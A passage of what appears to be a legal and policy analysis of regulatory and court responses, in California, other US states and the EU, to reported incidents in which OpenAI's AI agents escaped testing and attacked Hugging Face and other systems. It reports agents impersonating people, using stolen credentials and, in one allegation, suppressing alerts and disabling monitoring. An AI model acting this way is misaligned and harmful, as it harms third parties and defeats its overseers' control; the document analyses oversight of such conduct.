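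The reply is somewhat persuasive for dangers that both policies cover, because a court might accept that OpenAI had done the substance of the work and described it in different terms. The reply is much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI never made the assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework, which violates the law. If it made the assessment but left it out of its transparency reports, it seems to have broken the duty to summarise the results there. The law allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets, but a company must describe and justify them as far as it safely can. The allegation is therefore plausible, at least for loss of control, but only a court with access to OpenAI's internal records could settle it. The Midas Project can't seek a penalty itself, because SB 53 leaves that to the attorney general.

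The dispute also shows an awkward incentive for companies to write vague frameworks. OpenAI is exposed because it promised something specific, and a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project much less to check.

### What a violation costs

A simple model of deterrence compares what a company gains by breaking a rule with what it can expect to pay. If G is the gain, p the chance of being caught and penalised, and F the penalty, then breaking the rule pays when

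G > p × F.

SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and the law allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company with that revenue had a one-in-two chance of being caught, the expected cost of a maximum penalty would be $500,000, or 0.1 per cent of revenue. If the cap were instead 3 per cent of revenue, the maximum penalty would be $15 million and the expected cost $7.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of revenue.

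The gap widens as companies grow. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the expected cost under California's cap is still $500,000, or 0.005 per cent of revenue, while under the percentage cap it remains 1.5 per cent. Such a company takes in $1 million in less than an hour. If skipping an assessment lets it release a model even a day earlier, the fine alone is unlikely to deter it.

This calculation leaves out other reasons to comply. A lawsuit by the state would damage a company's reputation with customers, investors and the engineers it wants to hire, and it could make internal documents public. Penalties also accumulate, since the cap applies to each violation. If a court counted each of OpenAI's three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million, and it could be higher if each missing assessment counted separately. A company that breaks the rules repeatedly may also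 provoke a stricter law. Many managers also obey the law without working out whether doing so benefits the company.

Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. The $1 million is a maximum, and the actual penalty depends on the violation's severity. One in two is also probably too high for an incident that only the company knows about. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the resources of the agencies that enforce it. A larger fine would also give companies more reason to hide a violation, so p might fall as F rose. And if the state is right that the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable, the expected penalty for staying silent about an event like it was zero.

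### New York and Illinois

Two other states have copied California's model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as harmonising directly with SB 53. Illinois followed with a law signed in July 2026. According to KPMG's comparison, all three states use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and audits.

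| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
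| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| First annual state report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The faster deadlines would not have changed the Hugging Face case, because both states follow California's definition of a critical safety incident, which the case did not meet. The higher penalties don't change the deterrence calculation much. For the company with $500 million in revenue, a $3 million fine for a second violation, again with a one-in-two chance of being caught, has an expected cost of 0.3 per cent of revenue.

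The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could matter more. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with its framework. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An audit like this might have settled whether OpenAI assigned the missing risk tiers. It wouldn't assess whether the framework was any good, since the auditor measures the company against its own promises. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, much as Enron paid Arthur Andersen. By contrast, the law requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's own costs, so a company can't withdraw that money because it dislikes a finding.

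New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. KPMG explains that a New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and here the changes brought the text closer to California's. A weak first law can therefore limit later ones, because companies can cite "harmonising" with it as a respectable reason to ask for weaker requirements.

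In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Midas Project's complaint gives this view some support, since it relied entirely on documents that OpenAI had published. Disclosure helped much less in the Hugging Face case, where the important facts were in internal records that no one had to publish.

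### Attempts to change the law

OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53. On 21 August 2026, five days before it published its technical report on the break-in, it called for the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor such models for serious incidents, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's own security.

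This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's best-known incident. But the proposed definition depends on harm to a third party's confidential information, so it could leave out some of the warning signs that came before the attack. It wouldn't obviously cover agents that take over the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did. It might also miss the hijacking of the German website that Reuters linked to OpenAI, if the agents took no confidential information.

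Newsom's own proposals came later, in November recommendations that resulted from his September executive order. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Several of these ideas resemble parts of the bill he vetoed.

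SB 53's definitions had still not changed when Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 on 7 December. In *RTFB*, a favourable reading of the bill, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with real enforcement and evaluators embedded in the companies. The bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), it would lower the number of deaths or serious injuries needed for a catastrophic risk from more than 50 to one.

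That last change attracted the most attention, but it wouldn't have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable, because nobody was hurt. The bill covers such cases separately by requiring companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The bill can't advance until the legislature returns in January 2027, when Newsom will be leaving office. Congress could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal act that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

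## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026 a California official told lawmakers that the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in anyway, under two laws that don't mention AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Civil Code lets the state act against a public nuisance, a condition or activity that harms or obstructs a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road.

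California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The defendants are the business, OpenAI Group, and the non-profit that controls it, the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta also included up to a hundred unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a plaintiff add people after learning who they are.

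### Deception and unfairness

OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that the company removed safeguards from models during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own policies. These included the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

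To win on deception, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, or that a customer relied on the statements and lost money. OpenAI could reply that it was describing its research, not advertising a product. Nike made a similar argument about its statements on working conditions at its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that factual claims a company makes about its own operations to protect its sales can count as commercial speech, which the state can police for deception. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a judge can check a claim of constant monitoring against the company's records but can't do the same with a general promise to take safety seriously.

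One of Bonta's allegations looks doubtful. He writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, the company's own monitoring had already led staff to the agents, though it noticed late on either account.

The complaint also treats the agents' deception as fraud by OpenAI. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a breakdown of the suit on the forum LessWrong, lists impersonation and the use of stolen or falsified credentials. This part of the complaint seems weaker, since fooling another company's login system isn't obviously the same as misleading the public.

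In its unfairness claim, the state alleges that OpenAI developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. California's courts have not settled on a single test for unfairness to consumers, but a common one weighs the harm a practice does against the company's reasons for it. OpenAI could argue that it has to test whether models can hack before it can make them safe, but the state could accept that and still object to how OpenAI ran the tests.

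### The 80 incidents

Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At his press conference, he described 80 incidents "involving loss of control and access to third-party networks and websites", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri says most of the cases the company has identified were low in severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

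Both descriptions could be accurate. An agent that opened a web page without permission and a swarm that stole passwords might each count as one incident. The figure shows that the Hugging Face attack wasn't isolated, but not how many of the others were serious. Some apparently were, as the California Attorney General mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

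### Lead paint, opioids and public nuisance

Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance can be anything that obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant to have caused it. In Vinyas's reading, the state argues nuisance on two grounds, that the break-ins obstructed the use of property and that OpenAI's unsafe practices endanger everyone in California with an internet-connected device. The break-ins are well documented but hit a limited number of organisations. Millions of people face the wider danger, though it has mostly not materialised.

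Bonta's most useful precedent concerns lead paint. Santa Clara County sued several paint manufacturers in 2000, and other California counties and cities joined the suit. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a state appeals court agreed that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Merely making and selling the paint would not have been enough. The court limited their liability to homes built before 1951, which reduced a $1.15 billion judgment to about $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

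A similar theory failed in Oklahoma. In 2019 a judge there ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards the state's opioid crisis, ruling that its misleading marketing of painkillers was a public nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover making, marketing and selling lawful products. It reasoned that such products rarely violate a right the whole public shares, that manufacturers lose control of them after the sale, and that liability might otherwise never end.

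A San Francisco judge has to follow California's appeal courts but not Oklahoma's. OpenAI's case also differs from the opioid case because the agents ran on its own machines, in tests that it could have stopped, so the concern about products that the maker no longer controls doesn't apply. The state should also have little trouble proving that OpenAI knew of the risk, because, as Bonta points out, the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

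The lead-paint comparison works less well for the harm itself. The paint was still on the walls of identifiable homes and could be removed, whereas OpenAI's alleged nuisance is a way of running tests, which the company can say it has since changed. Bonta writes that OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since July, but an attack discovered after July may have happened earlier. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports newer evidence from Bonta, who claims that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. To show that the nuisance continues, the state will need more evidence of that kind, with dates.

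### What the state wants

The state wants an injunction against the unfair practices and an order to "abate" the nuisance, meaning to fix its cause. It also asks for restitution to anyone whose money OpenAI gained unfairly, the surrender of profits from the practices, its legal fees, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be

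80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Misleading statements can add up much faster. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of almost 242,000 violations.

Surrendering profits could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, but the state would have to connect the profits to the wrongdoing. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never sold. The state might find it easier to claim the revenue OpenAI earned from customers who subscribed because they believed its safety statements, but it would again have to prove deception.

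Vinyas calls the request for an injunction and abatement "somewhat underspecified". An order to test models safely would be too vague, because OpenAI must be able to tell when it is breaking the order, and a judge must be able to punish violations. A workable injunction would probably need to specify how OpenAI isolates its agents, who reviews the alerts and how quickly, and who outside the company checks its compliance.

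### Why go to court

SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely. OpenAI may argue that the legislature considered what to require of AI developers and chose not to require this. California's Supreme Court addressed this kind of argument in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), holding that another law shields a company from an unfairness claim only if that law clearly permits the conduct or bars the suit. SB 53 doesn't clearly permit anyone to test dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But a general ban on unfair conduct gives companies less warning than a statute with thresholds, since OpenAI will find out what counts as unfair testing only when a judge decides.

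Bonta could already demand documents without suing, and he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta alleges the company sent back public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive. Bonta could have asked a judge only to enforce the subpoena, but that would not have changed how OpenAI tests its models.

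Through discovery, each side in the lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and witnesses who lie commit perjury. Unlike the outside researchers, who had to accept OpenAI's limits, the state's lawyers can pursue anything relevant to the case, including who saw the agents' activity in May and who decided that cybersecurity tests could resume on 7 July. If a company defies orders to produce evidence, the judge can fine it or treat disputed facts as proven against it.

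A judge will probably decide the case without a jury, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. Each side may reject one judge without giving a reason, but neither can choose the replacement. Either side can appeal, which also protects OpenAI from an attorney general who overreaches.

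How much the public will learn is less certain. Court filings are normally open, but the parties often agree to keep discovery material confidential, and a settlement could end the case before any engineer testifies. The suit could also take years; the lead-paint case lasted 19. One commenter on Vinyas's post doubted that this suit would move fast enough to matter unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until trial. As of 17 November, Bot Mutiny had found no report of any ruling or of a response in court from OpenAI. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

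### "Every major AI lab"

According to Boone, Pusateri replied that the suit seems to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading laboratories have found. Anthropic, Meta and Google have said that their models broke into outside systems. The argument is weak as a legal defence, for much the same reason that a factory can't excuse its pollution by pointing to other polluters. It may even help the state, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee. It matters more to the unfairness claim, since a judge might ask whether OpenAI's precautions were worse than its rivals'.

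The reply is stronger as an argument about policy. An injunction would bind only OpenAI and leave its competitors free to run the same tests. Much of the evidence also comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the figure of 80. A company that searched its records less carefully would have less to admit, so other laboratories may conclude that it's safer not to look. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave him the number but withheld the details he needed to assess it. If a court agrees, the case will do less to discourage other companies from looking, because OpenAI will have got into trouble partly for withholding information.

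### The attorney general who approved OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general must make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, a duty set out in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. In October 2025 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a restructuring that made OpenAI's business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public mission. In return, the non-profit kept control of the business. The non-profit's safety and security committee could halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors had to consider only the mission, not investors' returns. The agreement is binding, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI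 over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

Bonta could therefore try to hold OpenAI to its agreement, or use his powers over charities. The complaint's title page cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws. This may be because the agreement's conditions don't fit the break-in well. A committee's power to halt a release is little use against a model that OpenAI never planned to release and that caused harm during testing. The promise about directors' priorities is more relevant, since Bonta now accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

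His part in the restructuring complicates his position. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) records that in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked him to revisit the deal, which they said failed to protect the non-profit's mission. If a trial showed that the Foundation had supervised the company badly, it would reflect on him, because he accepted that arrangement. He therefore has reason both to be seen acting against OpenAI and to keep the deal out of the case. He is also suing the Foundation, so he is asking a court to take as penalties some of the charitable assets he is responsible for protecting.

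Californians elect their attorney general every four years, so OpenAI can't appoint or dismiss Bonta. Elections give him a reason to act on public fears that an appointed regulator might ignore, but also to announce a lawsuit against a famous company, even though the result may come long after he has left office. He opened the investigation in September, during the election campaign, but sued almost two weeks after the vote on 3 November, so the date of the suit is poor evidence that he sued to win votes. He still has to persuade a judge to impose the injunction or penalties.

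### Florida and the other states

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, is a Republican, while Bonta is a Democrat. Uthmeier filed on 1 June, before the break-in, over the dangers of ChatGPT to its users, and named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the suit makes ten claims. Four accuse the defendants of unfair or deceptive business practices, and negligence and product liability account for two each. The other two allege a public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

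Eight more states sued on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, Boone reports, and families have brought similar claims. Vinyas, whose comparison also includes a suit by Texas, finds that most of the other states use the agents' attacks mainly to argue that OpenAI hid the risks from ChatGPT's users. The main victims in California's suit are instead the public and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked.

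Some of these states make more specific requests than California does, ranging from disclosure of incidents to a halt on evaluating or developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards. With several cases in different courts, one ruling against the public nuisance claims wouldn't end the litigation. But OpenAI could face conflicting orders about how to run the same tests.

### The attempt to stop frontier development

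On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that, like Bonta, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

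The non-profits must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Bonta sues on behalf of the people of California and doesn't need an injury of his own. Private plaintiffs could once sue on the public's behalf too under the Unfair Competition Law, but lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses. In 2004 voters restricted private suits to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and no one has yet lost either to a future catastrophe.

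The plaintiffs' best argument may rest on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it diverted to fight a practice that threatened its mission. Time spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count. A federal court would also require a concrete injury that had happened or was imminent. Hugging Face could show a loss far more easily, but Nvidia bought it in September, according to the CNBC report on Slashdot. Nvidia may not want to sue OpenAI, a large customer for its chips.

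Even a plaintiff with standing would be asking a judge to make policy for an industry. California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy or a regulator's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to enforce minimum nursing hours in care homes, even though the legislature had set the number. A judge who halted frontier AI would have to decide which models to cover, what would make it safe to resume, and how to weigh the benefits people would lose in the meantime. The order also wouldn't bind developers that aren't defendants, including those in China.

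Bonta has a better chance of avoiding this objection, because he wants one company to change its practices after an attack that has already happened. But if he wins, the judge will still have to decide what safe testing requires, which SB 53 left to the companies.

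## The European AI Office's first inquiries

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can give an AI company orders without first going to court, though it may have to defend them there afterwards. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before he can change how OpenAI tests its models. The Commission gained this power over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and sent its first formal questions to AI companies later that month. Lawyers dispute whether the power covers the break-in, because the EU's AI Act exempts much of what a company does with a model before releasing it.

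### What the Commission can do

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and the machines they run on. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu,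 a website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission sole power to enforce these rules and requires it to entrust the work to its AI Office. National regulators can ask the Commission to act.

The Commission usually starts with Article 91, which lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a further request if a company doesn't reply, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one.

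Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It must first consult a board of the member states, and it can order an evaluation only if the documents weren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The company then has to provide access, which can include source code. By contrast, the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face break-in couldn't run experiments on the main model involved.

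Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk, though it can require the latter only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate. Or it can accept a company's promises, make them binding and close the case. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that recall was available "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. But recalling a model does little good if the company never released it, as with the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

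Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine under Article 101 as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limit is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. It can fine a company for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure.

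Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. Article 101 lets the courts cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the EU treaties, a company also normally has two months to ask the General Court to annul any other binding decision, such as an order to withdraw a model. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. A company probably couldn't stop an investigation at the outset. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that opening proceedings is only a preparatory step and that a company must wait for the final decision before suing.

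### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv about the requests on 26 August. Some reports give the date as 1 September, based on coverage of a written statement by Virkkunen, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

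*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of them apparently had to answer only about copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published the required summary of their training data. The safety questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen wouldn't name these developers, and said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

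She named three topics. The first was security, which in August she described as preventing people or an AI from stealing a model. By October, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, she was also asking whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of. The second was how much access companies give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. The third was how companies monitor the use of a model after release.

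The questions about security cover some of what OpenAI kept out of the independent investigation of the break-in, and the AI Office can penalise a false answer. But the public may learn less from the Office than it did from the researchers, because the Commission has not published its questions or the replies.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August, the EU could get access to the most capable models only if the companies agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that, in talks with the companies, the Commission was still working out who in the EU institutions would get access to an OpenAI model, and that Anthropic was harder to deal with.

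Both companies told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before telling the public. Officials were considering whether to "follow up more formally", they said on 31 July, according to a news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator. The emergency office in California, OpenAI's home state, decided that the Hugging Face break-in didn't have to be reported, so the Commission was better informed than the state, at least at first.

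The companies then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission has confirmed the requests but hasn't publicly explained what was missing. It is unclear whether the two companies received these requests in August with the other recipients. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen first identified them as recipients in October, along with several unnamed Chinese firms. Later reports say the requests went out in October.

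In November, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). OpenAI had already told California that there had been more than 80 incidents, but gave little detail.

By 6 December the Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

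### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. Several lawyers concluded in October that the Act therefore didn't cover the summer's incidents. For the Hugging Face break-in, that conclusion is correct only if OpenAI was testing its models, the models weren't yet on the market, and the exemption covers damage done to outsiders during a test.

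OpenAI was clearly testing, since the agents were working on ExploitGym. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face is a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. Nobody at OpenAI meant to try the agents out on Hugging Face, so this exception probably doesn't help the Commission.

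Whether the models were on the market depends partly on dates. The research model was never on the market, but about one agent in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages, in June and July, and the attack began on 11 July. The Act treats a model as placed on the market once a company first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Tests on GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore still exempt unless customers in the EU could already use it by then. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined in September to say which versions were available in the EU. OpenAI might also argue that a version tested with fewer safeguards isn't the product it sells. The same questions arise for each Claude model in Anthropic's incidents.

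The extent of the exemption is less clear. The Commission could start from the other models that OpenAI sells in Europe. For those with systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce risks that may stem from their "development" as well as from their sale or use. If everything before release were exempt, that word would seem to have no purpose. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission is considering a similar argument, in which the incidents would count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

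The lawyers can fairly reply that Article 55 applies to one model at a time, and that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, "development" means the development of a model that the company later sells. The Commission could ask how OpenAI managed the risks while it was building GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would have no authority over a research model that the company never released.

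According to the Act's preamble, the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights, which implies that some internal uses might be covered. The agents stole passwords, so the Commission could argue that this use wasn't purely internal. But a preamble can't override an article, and courts are reluctant to uphold fines under rules that a company couldn't have understood in advance.

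The lawyers' reading therefore looks stronger for the research model, while the Commission's looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, provided OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe. A case about Sol would concern only a small minority of the agents, but that might be enough, because the violation would be OpenAI's failure to assess the risk, however many agents took part.

Timing is another difficulty, because OpenAI's duties applied in July but the article on fines didn't take effect until 2 August. A fine for the break-in itself would invite the objection that it was retroactive. The Commission would be safer showing that the same faults continued into August, or that the company's answers were misleading. The exemption doesn't stop the Commission from asking questions, because it needs the facts to work out whether a model on the market was involved.

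If the lawyers are right, the Act has the same gap as SB 53 for unreleased models. The gap is at least partly deliberate, since the exemption protects university groups and small companies that would otherwise need to satisfy a regulator before they had a product.

### Who controls the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission, as the Commission's *European AI Office* page states, rather than a separate agency with its own board. AI companies don't appoint its staff or pay for its work, so it is more independent of them than a private auditor is. It is much less independent of politicians, because its staff work under Virkkunen, whom Finland's government nominated, and the Commission makes the final decisions on fines and recalls.

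The Office also has to promote the industry it regulates. Its mission includes supporting the development and use of AI in Europe, and the remit of its lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing models. Withdrawing a leading model would protect people from its risks, but it would also take the model away from European businesses that the Office encourages to use AI.

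The Commission can also propose changes to the law it enforces. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, and the EU has since postponed them to December 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal didn't directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted that the proposal would also have given the AI Office more systems to supervise.

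Trade is a more obvious source of pressure. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could provoke him, and the Commission, which would impose it, also negotiates trade for the EU. The Commission also wants American support for a global agreement on AI. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, EU leaders hope that Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make an agreement easier to reach. No public evidence shows that trade has delayed the inquiry, but the Commission publishes so little about it that an outsider couldn't distinguish a delay for diplomatic reasons from ordinary legal caution.

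The companies also helped to write the standard by which the Office will judge them. The Act allows the AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up a code of practice, which providers can rely on to show that they meet their duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and the companies commented on drafts and attended workshops held for them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. The code is still firmer than the standards companies write for themselves under SB 53, because its signatories share one text and the Commission had to approve it. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, several European campaign groups and researchers object that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and argue that the EU needs staff who can check those declarations.

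Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit's staff have technical backgrounds. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain, which co-wrote the open letter, thinks supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030, Lawfare reports. The safety unit might manage a few investigations at once, but it would struggle to evaluate every major model closely.

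The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, can supply some of the missing expertise. A simple majority of the panel can vote to send the Office an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Office to request information, run an evaluation and ask for measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company if a third of its members agree. The Commission doesn't have to act in either case, but it would be embarrassing to have ignored the panel's formal warning if something then went wrong.

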